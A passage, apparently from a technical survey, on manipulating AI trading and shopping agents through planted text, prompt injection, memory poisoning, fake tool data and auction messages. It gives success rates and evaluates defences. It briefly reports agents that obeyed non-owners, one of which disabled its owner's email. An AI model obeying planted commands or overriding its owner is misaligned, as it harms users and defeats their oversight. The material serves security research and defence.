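| Qwen-72B | 4.0¢ | 0.0¢ | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Gemma-27B | 1.1¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.04 |

Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. The profit figures, unlike the impact column, show that Qwen-72B and Gemma-27B have low impact scores partly because they were earning almost nothing before the attack. They also show that the four smallest models ended up losing money, which means at least one firm was selling below cost, while the larger open models ended up with roughly zero profit.

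#### Why no belief about demand explains it

The agents already have the demand formula. Lee and Park prove that a Bayesian agent has the same best action in two contexts if both give it the same beliefs, goals and options, provided there is only one best action or a fixed way to break ties. An agent should therefore ignore the sentence if it treats the stated formula as authoritative and doesn't read the sentence as information about its rival.

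Prices this low would not be justified even if the agent doubted the formula or expected the rival to read the same gloomy sentence and cut its price, as it reasonably might. The best price in any round is 1 + 0.25/(1 − q), where q is the firm's own share of customers. That is above $1.25 even if demand collapses or the rival gives its goods away. Only a belief that customers had become much more sensitive to price could make the best price lower than that, and the sentence contains no information about that. No belief about customers justifies selling below cost in a market that neither firm can leave. The Bayesian limit fails here because the text changes the agent's action without giving the agent a reason to change it in this way.

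Most of the open models were not good Bayesian pricers. Two firms charging $1.25 would each earn 12 cents, and six of the nine open models earned less than that even without an attack.

The controls support the view that the sentence's content matters, not just the presence of extra text. Lee and Park tested three of the small models with three neutral sentences, such as a statement that firms submit prices each round. None of the nine comparisons with an unedited report was significant on its own, whereas the effect of the "stagnating" sentence was significant for all three models. Pooling the neutral sentences showed a smaller drop for Llama-8B. A rule-based agent that computes its best price from the formula was necessarily unaffected, because it never reads the sentence. GPT-4o-mini's response to a sentence about "stabilizing" conditions and steady demand may be the most telling result.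 That sentence agrees with the formula, but the model's average profit still fell from 29.1 cents to 0.6.

#### Who would want to do this

A rival firm might not benefit from this attack. In the two-firm market, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as much as the target's, so an attacker with a similar pricing agent would lose most of its own profit too. Customers benefit because they pay less, so a large buyer would have a better motive than a competitor, unless the competitor hoped to drive the target out of business.

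A profit-seeking rival would rather push prices up. Changing number formats raised Llama-8B's index by 1.28 on average, and reordering raised it by 0.99. But these increases are weak evidence, because the same model's index with no attack differed by 2.0 between two sets of runs. It was −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the runs for the controls. The effect of the "stagnating" sentence on Llama-8B is better supported, because it was large compared with both baselines.

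Lee and Park assume that the attacker has access to the data, and suggest that this access could come through a firm that formats prices or supplies market commentary. They have no evidence that competitors do this. The nine open models and both GPT-4o models date from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, so the size of the effect on the models firms would deploy in late 2026 is unknown.

#### Two defences

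Input canonicalization cleans the data before the agent reads it. Lee and Park's filter removes any line that begins with the label "Market signal:", strips dollar signs and notes about averages, and converts whole cents into dollars. The filter removed the sentence every time and raised Gemma-9B's index from −3.84 to +0.36. GPT-4o's index rose from −1.88 to +0.08, still short of its original +0.61. The filter identifies the sentence by its label, so an attacker who could omit the label would get past it. It would also discard genuine news about demand.

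The other defence, decision boundary anchoring, constrains the agent's answer. The prompt includes instructions to keep the price above cost, between $1.00 and $2.50, and within 15% of the agent's last price, and ordinary code then enforces the same limits. This stopped the target from selling at a loss, but firms using the four small models still earned only about 1 to 3 cents a round. Firms using Claude Haiku 4.5 earned less with the defence than without it. Lee and Park also wrote new sentences to undermine the constraints, for instance by calling equilibrium estimates outdated. Most of the damage remained in several cases, though none of the new sentences did more harm than the original.

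The constraints can also change prices when nobody attacks. In one set of runs, they raised Qwen-7B's index from −1.52 to +0.84, close to the monopoly level, so customers would pay more. A higher index is therefore not evidence that a defence has restored normal behaviour.

Lee and Park also trained simple classifiers on four models' internal activations, and the linear ones separated attacked from unattacked inputs perfectly. Such classifiers might help with monitoring, but they were tested on the same edits they were trained on, and detecting an edit doesn't show whether it will do harm.

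### The price of a phrase

Experiments on shopping agents often measure how frequently a phrase gets an agent to choose a product. If two products are otherwise identical and cost the same, a Bayesian buyer is indifferent between them, so it can always pick the one with the nicer wording and lose nothing. The wording is harmful only if the agent will pay more for a product because of it.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure exactly that. They show a model two products with the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, add a sentence to one, and raise that product's price in steps up to 26%. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model picks the product no more than half the time. They alternate which product carries the sentence and which appears first, and ran 113,472 trials in all. These are the results for headphones,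 as a percentage of the price:

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
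| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| A neutral sentence | 2.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Jev is a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

On GPT-4o, both the neutral sentence and the claim of 10,000 customers won almost every trial at equal prices. The neutral sentence is worth 2% and the customer claim 13%, a difference the usual measure would miss. The customer claim, if true, may be good evidence of quality, so a rational agent could pay something for it. In the first row, however, both products carry the same fact. GPT-4o would pay about $33 more for a $150 pair because its listing mentions the buyers who keep it and not those who return it. That exceeds the $20 overpayment that counts as a successful attack in the headphone threat model.

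A seller couldn't count on getting the whole $33 premium, because it arises only when the rival's listing uses the unflattering version, and the seller doesn't write that listing. A rival would soon switch to the flattering version too, and then neither would have an advantage. A seller has the best chance of getting the premium against competitors who haven't learned what the agents respond to.

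The figures are also rough. They come from six pairs of headphones, and the estimates for the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair. Rewording the task changed the strongest effects by up to 8 points. Comparing models is even harder, because a model whose choices depend little on price will pay a large premium for anything. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and it kept choosing some products at more than double the price.

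The keep-or-return wording did not affect Jev, but the format of the product details did. When Buecheler and colleagues passed it the same details as structured data instead of plain text, the premium for the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%. A marketplace controls this format even if a seller does not.

### Position, badges and speed

A marketplace also controls the order of the products and the badges on them. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to measure how these affect the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each page shows eight products in two rows of four. They made 500 versions of the page in each product category, shuffling the positions, assigning badges at random and varying prices, ratings and review counts. They then fitted a standard choice model, in which product j has utility Uⱼ and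 the agent picks it with probability exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

The weights in U show how the agents trade one feature for another. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to U, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A seller that gains the badge can therefore raise its price by 92% without losing sales, since exp(1.060 / 1.623) = 1.92. The same calculation gives 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" badge slightly lowered sales on all three models.

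Some of the badge's effect may be reasonable, because real marketplaces don't award badges at random and an agent can treat one as evidence. The effect of position is harder to justify. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to select it, up from 4.5%. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the two on the right. These differences make it less plausible that the models had learned a true fact about how shops rank products. Telling the agents to ignore position did not fix the problem, and neither did replacing the page with a plain list of data.

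A seller can use another model to tailor its product description to the buyers' models. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent the market shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one description without inventing features. On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. Since the seller can test rewrites on its own copy of the model before publishing one, the best result is a better guide to the risk than the average. However, a model update can make those tests outdated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

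#### Markets where sellers answer back

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, where sellers can send messages and offers as well as write listings. Each customer and each business has its own agent, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers want particular meals or building services, and their agents must find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price. Some businesses add false claims to their descriptions, such as a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers or a food-poisoning scare at their competitors.

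Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these claims, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded little. GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. Because GPT-4o was easier to sway than the newer GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, its large premiums in Buecheler and colleagues' headphone test may overstate the effect on more recent models. An agent that believes a fake Michelin listing may still be reasoning correctly from a false belief about how honest sellers are. Checking the claim would protect it, but the keep-or-return wording contains no claim to check.

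All the models tended to accept the first offer. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases third offers almost never won, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The gap was smallest for GPT-4.1 in the market for building services, where first offers won 60% of the time and third offers won 13%. These rates don't show how much money customers lost, since that depends on how good the later offers were. But a seller that knows about this tendency can answer faster and charge more without saying anything false.

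When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A Bayesian with unlimited time could avoid this loss by ignoring the extra 97 businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses fill up the context and make a bad first offer more likely.

#### Newer models and harder measurements

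*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests how several models from 2026 choose between software tools based on their descriptions. On a scale where zero means no preference, promotional wording had an effect of 0.46 on DeepSeek-V3, 0.32 on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.18 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's figure does not reflect only resistance to advertising, because it is low partly as a result of Claude picking whichever tool came second in 74% of those trials. When the promotional description carried a "sponsored" label, Claude chose that tool less often than chance. This fits the small penalty that Allouah and colleagues found, but it depends on the advertiser disclosing the advertisement.

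Tests in which agents talk to each other are harder to interpret. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) studies a scam in which a seller asks for money in advance, with the same model playing buyer and seller. If the scam fails, it is unclear whether the model was unwilling to cheat as the seller or suspicious as the buyer. The paper proposes using one fixed buyer against every seller, which would also match the threat models here, where the victim is fixed and the attacker varies.

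It is also easy to mistake real information for manipulation. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) avoids this in a test of preselected products. The shop preselects one product of each pair in half the runs and the other in the rest. The preselected product is therefore no better on average than the alternative, so any overall preference for it must come from the preselection.

### Taking the wording out of the decision

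If agents respond to text that contains no information, a shop or an agent's developer can try to remove such text before the model reads it. For example, a program could convert "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" into a return rate of 10% and show every product's rate in the same form. This would eliminate the effect of keep-or-return wording in listings the program can parse, but it would not correct a false return rate and could miss claims outside the text. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes an attack that adds fake best-seller badges to a product's photograph without changing the page's text.

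Position needs a different treatment, because a list has to have some order. Shuffling the list is fair to sellers on average, but each purchase still depends on the shuffle. The developer could instead have the agent make the final choice twice, with the two best candidates in opposite orders, and buy the cheaper one if the answers disagree. This takes one extra call to the model. It would stop a seller from charging more just because of its position, but not from charging more because of a phrase that gets its product chosen in both orders.

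Protecting buyers individually may not be enough to protect the market. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that prices stay informative despite agents' mistakes if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. A phrase that sways every agent running on the same model makes their mistakes correlated. Prices would then reflect which sellers had found the phrase, as well as what buyers wanted.

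## Attacks that change what the agent is trying to do

The headphone agent is still shopping for its user even when a biased listing badly misleads it. In a prompt injection attack, a seller hides a command in a listing, and the model reads it along with everything else. The agent may then stop shopping for its user and start on the seller's task, such as shipping the headphones to another address.

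In ordinary game theory, no player can change what another player is trying to do. In the stochastic game described earlier, a rival can change what player i sees and what player i's actions earn, and it can bribe or threaten the player. But the payoff Rᵢ is part of the rules, and player i keeps choosing whatever raises it. Game theorists allow for mistakes, such as the "trembling hand" that occasionally picks the wrong action, but these happen at random and no opponent chooses them.

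Even an agent unsure what its user wants learns nothing about that from a command in a listing, by Bayes' rule, because the seller would write the same command whatever the user wanted. We could still keep the payoff fixed by supposing that the agent mistakes the seller's words for the user's. The earlier formula for the agent separates the request p from the record Tr, but the model receives both as text, and nothing in the text proves who wrote which part. Whether the command changes the payoff or the agent mistakes its source, someone who can write into Tr can sometimes supply a new p.

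### Partly corrupted agents

"Sometimes" has to go into the model. Let q be the probability that planted text makes the agent act on the attacker's goal. The agent's policy is then a mixture:

f = (1 − q) · (policy for the user's goal) + q · (policy for the attacker's goal)

The value of q depends on the text, the rest of the context and the action. For example, an agent may obey a command to open a page and then refuse a command to pay.

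The standard models of corruption in computer science treat each party as either honest or corrupted. In the Dolev-Yao model of cryptographic protocols, from 1983, the attacker controls the network. It can read, block, alter and forge messages, but it can't break the encryption, and honest parties follow the protocol whatever messages they receive. In the Byzantine fault model of distributed computing, from 1982, corrupted parties may do anything and the others follow the protocol. Without digital signatures, the honest parties can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all parties are corrupted. In both models, reading a message never corrupts an honest party.

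Suppose four agents must agree before a payment goes out, using a protocol that tolerates one corrupted party, and a planted text corrupts each agent with probability 13%. If the agents fail independently, the text corrupts two or more of them 8% of the time. If they all run on the same model and the text works on all of them or none, that probability rises to 13%, so four agents are no safer than one. We could instead count every agent that reads untrusted text as corrupted, which is safe but would rule out using agents to shop.

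A low q may not deter attackers either. The thief in the earlier examples spent $10 on each purchase it attacked. With an injection, it can spend $10 on one listing that a thousand agents read. If each agent that obeys loses $200 to the thief, the thief breaks even when one agent in 20,000 obeys.

### The AIOracle game

Cryptographers define security through games, in which a system is secure if no efficient attacker wins much more often than a baseline. The AIOracle game applies this method to language models. An AIOracle has two procedures. LEARN turns training data into a model, and INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model and returns a result. A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write φ as a program in general, but the definitions require only that it has a value.

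The baseline is completeness. An AIOracle is p-complete if, for every efficient procedure that produces a prompt and a context without access to the model, φ equals 1 with probability at least p. Robustness against an attacker comes from a second game:

1. LEARN trains the model. If the threat model allows it, the attacker alters some of the training data.
2. The attacker inspects the model, sends it queries, or does neither, depending on its capabilities.
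3. The attacker chooses the prompt and, if allowed, the context.
4. INFER returns a result. The attacker wins if φ = 0, unless the win is trivial, as when it trained the model to make that very error.

The attacker's advantage is Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p), and the system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. Suppose the headphone agent chooses badly at most 5% of the time when nobody has studied its model, and a seller who can query a copy of the model raises this to 18%. The seller's advantage is then 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13.

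Completeness is meant to describe behaviour without an attacker, but the definition covers every efficient procedure, including one that pastes a well-known injection into the context. An agent that obeys that injection 90% of the time is therefore at most 0.1-complete. Since no attacker can win more than 100% of the time, an attacker's advantage over that 90% failure rate can't exceed 0.1, and the agent counts as 0.1-secure despite failing so often. A better measure is 1 − p + ε, the highest failure rate that the two guarantees together allow.

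In other respects the game is stricter than our marketplace. Its attacker writes the user's prompt, while a seller controls only part of the context, so a guarantee proved in the game would also hold for the headphone purchase. The game also counts every failure equally, so we would have to build a threshold into φ, like the $20 in the headphone threat model, to keep a $1 overpayment from counting the same as a stolen $200.

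The framework also yields a result about the confidentiality of training data. In a common definition, the attacker picks all but one of the n training records and offers two candidates for the last. A coin flip decides which candidate is used in training, and the attacker inspects the trained model and guesses which it was. The data are confidential to degree ε if no attacker guesses correctly with probability above ½ + ε.

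Suppose a marketplace trains a classifier on n listings, each labelled honest or fraudulent, and then reverses the labels one at a time. Each reversal changes one record, so it can shift the probability of a given answer on a new listing by at most 2ε. All n reversals together shift it by at most 2nε. But they must turn a classifier that gives the right label with probability p into one that gives the opposite label with probability p. It follows that p − (1 − p) ≤ 2nε, or

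p ≤ ½ + nε

With 1,000 listings and ε = 0.0001, the classifier is right at most 60% of the time. If ε shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, as cryptographers usually require, the classifier is barely better than random guessing.

This proof assumes that training treats the two label names alike. At ε = 0.001 its bound is 1.5, which excludes nothing, so weaker protection of each record is compatible with a useful classifier. A user's spending cap is a different kind of secret because it is in the context, not the training data. We can protect it in the definition by setting φ to 0 for any result that reveals it.

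### How often web agents obey

The game defines q's role but not its value. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates q on copies of six popular websites, including Amazon and Gmail. It combines 18 ordinary tasks with 35 injection templates to make 630 cases, and places the injected text where a real attacker could write, such as in a post or a calendar entry. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link.

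| Model | User's tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average is 25%. Llama's low figure may reflect limited ability more than resistance to attack, since it also failed most of the ordinary tasks. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites evidence that injections still work on more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

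Korgul and colleagues argue that clicks are the right thing to measure because, after a click, the attacker controls everything the agent sees. The attacker can then easily deliver further commands, but the agent may still refuse them, so the 13% click rate is not the chance of losing money. A real attacker could also get a higher click rate, because the 13% averages over all the templates and the attacker would use the best one. Buttons worked more than three times as often as links, and wording that referred to the user's task raised success by up to nearly six times. The measure is too strict for sabotage, because in 639 of the 3,780 runs the agent met the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without finishing, which would satisfy an attacker who only wanted the task to fail.

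Attacks that worked on GPT-5 worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues infer that an attacker should develop injections against the strongest model. Much of this asymmetry arises because attacks succeeded in far fewer cases on GPT-5 (about 82) than on DeepSeek-R1 (about 271). Roughly 73 cases were shared, which is 89% of GPT-5's total and 27% of DeepSeek-R1's. The overlap matters more for defence than the asymmetry does. If the models failed independently, only 43% of the successful cases on GPT-5 would also have been successful on DeepSeek-R1. Running the four payment agents on different models would therefore help less than independent failures would suggest.

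### Corruption that outlasts the task

An injection on a web page normally stops working when the task ends and the program clears the context, but memory can carry it into later sessions. An agent with memory ends each session by updating what it has stored, Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session. It begins the next session by retrieving whatever seems relevant to the new request. If τₜ contains a planted command, U may save it as one of the user's preferences.

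Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one text in one tool result during an agent's first session and then left the agent alone for up to 60 sessions. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, with five different memory systems in turn, and did office, travel and banking tasks. These are the results for texts that another model had refined against each memory system, on later tasks of the same kind:

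| Memory system | Obeyed in the first session | Retrieved in later sessions | Obeyed when retrieved | Obeyed in later sessions | Runs with any later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 26% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| A-MEM | 19% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | 25% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |

The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth, so a defender can lower it by making retrieval rarer or obedience less likely. With every memory system, the agent obeyed more often in later sessions than in the session where it first read the text, so a test that stops after the first session would miss most of the harm. Letta's last two figures are close, which suggests that an affected agent obeyed in most of its later sessions, almost like a corrupted party in the Byzantine model.

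When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks of different kinds, the effect faded over time with four of the systems. With Letta, which keeps a short core memory permanently in the context, the agent still obeyed about 15% of the time more than 30 sessions later. But this result depended on starting with an empty memory. When about 50 sessions of harmless conversation came first, the planted text rarely reached the core memory and the agent never obeyed it later. Under the same condition with Memora, the agent obeyed in only 5% of later sessions, but 45% of runs still had at least one such session, which is enough to send a payment to the wrong account. *MemPoison* (2026) also reports lasting corruption with 500 records in memory, at 39% to 44% on its own measure. Larger memories appeared to dilute the useful records along with the poisoned ones.

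*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which researchers poisoned the conversation history of ElizaOS, a system for agents that handle cryptocurrency. Different users shared that history, so text planted in one conversation redirected other people's payments to the attacker's wallet. The paper models such attacks as a change δ to the context with size at most β. A limit on size suits images, where a small change is hard to see, but in text, altering a single wallet address can divert an entire payment. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) offers a test suite that compares cryptocurrency agents under corrupted memory and corrupted tool output, which helps show which of the two causes the harm.

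Some agents store even their instructions in files they can rewrite. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, had twenty researchers test such agents for two weeks in February 2026. Agents took orders from people who were not their owners, and one disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret. The set-up did not follow the software's security advice, and the study does not report how often such failures occurred. Even so, if an agent can edit its own instructions, an attacker who persuades it once can change p permanently.

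#### False records of past trades

An attacker can also mislead a trading agent about what it owns by tampering with its memory. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave agents $5,000 and replayed one October's prices for about 100 large US stocks. At intervals, the attacker added invented trades to the file in which the agent kept its positions. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 1.88% over the month, compared with 7.81% without the attack, a difference of about $297. One that followed a fixed sequence of steps lost 0.17% instead of gaining 0.99%, a difference of about $58.

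The invented trades stayed in the file, so each later session built on them. But Yan and colleagues kept adding more, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a single entry would last. One month is also too short to say much about returns. In a related attack, the software told the first agent that it held none of a certain stock, so the agent kept buying it. The agent's return rose to 9.83% because the stock went up, but its largest holding grew from 26% to 44% of the portfolio on average. Judged by profit alone, this attack appears to have helped the first agent, but the same kind of tampering lost the second agent 61% of its money.

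These agents were still trying to make money for their principal, but they had wrong beliefs about their holdings. A false position is easier to catch than a false user preference, because ordinary code can check the agent's position against the broker's record before each trade. There is no outside record for checking whether the user really asked to send all future invoices to a new address.

### What separating instructions from data can prove

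The usual remedy for injection is to keep instructions and data apart. Some developers train models to prioritize the user's words over text from web pages. This can lower q, but it gives no guarantee about untested texts. A stronger approach is to build the separation into the program.

For the headphone purchase, a planning model could read only the user's request and write a short program. Ordinary code runs the program, which searches the marketplace, collects each pair's price, rating and delivery date, buys the cheapest pair that qualifies, and ships it to the user's saved address. A second model reads the listings but can return only numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers.

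Ordinary code already prevents anything in a listing from changing the $200 cap. We can now prove that, for a given request, listings can't change the program, the delivery address or the number of pairs either, because nothing that sets these values takes the listings as input. This property is called noninterference, and it holds even if q = 1 for the second model. For the swap agent, the same design fixes the slippage limit at 1%, so no message can raise it to 5%.

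This makes the agent less flexible. If a listing mentions that the headphones need an adapter, the program can't react unless its author anticipated that. Letting the planning model read the listing would solve this but reopen the channel for attacks. Letting a model revise the security policy mid-task based on what it has read would do the same.

A second model can also be used to approve or reject what the first proposes. In the AIOracle framework, the pair's failure probability is at most the sum of the two models' failure probabilities, so a 0.95-complete model with a 0.97-complete checker is at least 0.92-complete. A similar sum bounds the attacker's success, but that bound is useful only if both models are already hard to fool. A checker that reads the same listing is also open to the same injection.

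Noninterference also leaves the values themselves unprotected. Of the three attackers in the earlier example, separation stops only the saboteur, who diverts the parcel to a dead address. It doesn't stop the seller whose fake reviews produce a false rating, or the thief who posts a convincing listing for a pair that never ships. Either can win the sale by undercutting the honest shops, and the thief then keeps the whole payment. In both cases the program runs as written and the price stays under the $200 cap.

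### Tools that return false data

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attacker in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* and call the attack adversarial environmental injection. They write the agent as a function A(q, e), where q is a query (not a probability here) and e is the environment, meaning everything the agent's tools return. The attacker replaces e with τ(e) to change the agent's answer. The attacker can't alter the agent's instructions or model, and gives no commands.

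The experiments covered about 11,000 runs on five agents. In the content attack, agents had to judge factual claims after the attacker had replaced some of the ten passages they retrieved with false ones. When agents gave a verdict, it was wrong 8% of the time without an attack, 40% with one false passage, 56% with three and 58% with five. False passages written in the plain style of a news agency misled agents more often than those written as academic prose or rumour.

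In the navigation attack, agents followed references through a collection of 9,878 real papers, to which the attacker had added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent could get caught in the loop without believing any of the fake papers' claims. Once agents entered it, more than half of their retrievals were of fake papers. On a marketplace, a seller might link its listings in a circle of "related products" so that the agent runs out of steps before it reaches a competitor.

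Zhan and colleagues later repeated both attacks on five newer models:

| Agent | Wrong verdicts with half the passages poisoned | Runs that entered a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 39.1% | 51.1% |
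| Qwen3.5-397B (newer) | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (newer) | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (newer) | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Zhan and colleagues point out that Llama's 5.6% is misleading. The model followed references in only 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended in a loop. The older agents other than Llama entered loops 72.7% of the time on average, the same as the newer agents, although the newer agents gave wrong verdicts less often.

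Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to one attack barely predicts its resistance to the other. Their main evidence is a classifier that learned to predict which runs of one attack would succeed. On the other attack, it scored 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that success in each attack goes with different features of a run, such as wording or the pattern of tool calls. It doesn't show that the agents' strengths are unrelated, and the table suggests that they are related. Among the older agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both attacks if we exclude Llama, and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were the best two on each. A safer conclusion is that doing well against the content attack doesn't make an agent safe from the navigation attack, since even Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered a loop in more than half its runs.

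Trading agents are exposed to the content attack whenever they read the news. Wang and Saxena gave three models released in 2026 a position in a stock and one fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. They did the same after reading the forged press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes. Separating instructions from data wouldn't have helped, because a headline is data and the agent's job is to react to it.

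Wang and Saxena recommend checking a story against other sources and putting emergency stops and loss limits in code outside the model. None of the 15 academic trading designs they reviewed describes checking both a story's origin and whether other sources confirm it, and none describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Such a halt works whatever the headline claims, but it also delays the sale when the news is true.

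## Measuring extractable value when attackers also control language

Most attackers so far have had one kind of power. Searchers placed trades around a swap, and sellers wrote text for shopping agents to read. But one firm could run the relay that receives our agent's swap and also publish the market commentary that the agent reads before trading. Calculating how much value that firm could extract requires a measure that covers both trades and text.

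Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose one in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, an October 2026 survey of systems through which agents hire and pay one another without a central platform. They call it generative extractable value (GEV):

GEV = sup { V(σ) : σ ∈ Σ_ctx } − sup { V(σ) : σ ∈ Σ_∅ }

The definition follows one party, such as the firm above, and holds everyone else's strategies fixed. A strategy for that party is σ, and V(σ) is the value it can expect to capture, before subtracting what it spent to acquire its powers. The supremum, sup, is the best value available in a set of strategies, or the limit if the party can always do slightly better. There are four sets:

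| Set | What the party may do |
|---|---|
| Σ_∅ | Play its ordinary role, send messages that contain only the relevant facts, and leave alone the documents that other agents retrieve |
| Σ_ord | Also control the order of transactions |
| Σ_msg | Also choose the content of messages that other parties' models read |
| Σ_ctx | Also control what those models retrieve or how software assembles their context |

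Each set contains the one above it, so the best value never falls from one row to the next. GEV is the rise in the best value from the first row to the last.

The first step, from Σ_∅ to Σ_ord, resembles MEV but has a different baseline. Bartoletti and Zunino measure gains relative to doing nothing, so all $1,000 that an attacker could earn around our agent's swap counted as MEV. GEV measures gains relative to what an honest participant would earn. If honest participation includes rebalancing the exchange after the swap, and nobody else rebalances it first, the baseline is $909 and ordering power adds only $91.

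(A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Extraction Is Conserved*, written under the handle "schelling", uses the same abbreviation for "generalized extractable value". That is the amount participants receive beyond their average marginal contribution to a protocol, and it includes such things as early investors' profits. The two quantities aren't comparable.)

### An auction with persuadable bidders

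Sun and colleagues apply their definition to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that knows how much it values the item should bid exactly that amount. Its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding more can only make it win at a loss, and bidding less can only make it miss a profitable win.

The bidders in the model would follow this advice if they read a plain statement of the facts, but other wording can move their bids:

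bᵢ = vᵢ + δᵢ(m), with |δᵢ(m)| ≤ δ

Here vᵢ is the item's value to bidder i, bᵢ is the bidder's bid, m is the message the bidder reads, and δᵢ(m) is the shift the message causes. The constant δ limits the size of every shift. The attacker may change the wording of the plain statement m₀ but not its task-relevant facts, so every message the attacker sends must satisfy φ(m) = φ(m₀), where the function φ extracts those facts from a message.

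Suppose three agents value an item at $100, $95 and $90, and the seller finds a text that raises all their bids equally:

| Shift | Bids | Price | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100, $95, $90 | $95 | $5 |
| $5 | $105, $100, $95 | $100 | $0 |
| $8 | $108, $103, $98 | $103 | −$3 |

The same agent wins each time, and the price rises by the full shift. With a shift of $8, the winner pays $103 for something worth $100 to it. The seller doesn't need to know anyone's value. The seller's GEV is therefore at least δ, provided that some text can produce the full shift for every bidder. Wording alone can't earn the seller more than δ, because no bid can exceed its bidder's value by more than δ. The result also assumes that bidders face no cap on their bids and can't withdraw once they see the price.

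A buyer could use the same power to lower its rivals' bids. If the agent with the $100 value lowered them by $5, it would pay $90 instead of $95.

An auditor who sees only the bids can't detect either attack. Bids of $105, $100 and $95 could also come from truthful agents with those values, and the auction itself runs correctly.

Uneven shifts can also send the item to a bidder who values it less. Suppose two agents value it at $100 and $91. One message lowers the first agent's bid to $95, and another raises the second's to $96. The second agent wins and pays $95 for something worth $91 to it. Welfare, here the item's value to whoever receives it, falls by $9.

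With shifts of at most $5, the loss can never exceed $10. To see why, call the winner w and the bidder with the highest value h. The winner's bid is at most δ above its value, the other bidder's bid is at most δ below its value, and the winner bid at least as much. So

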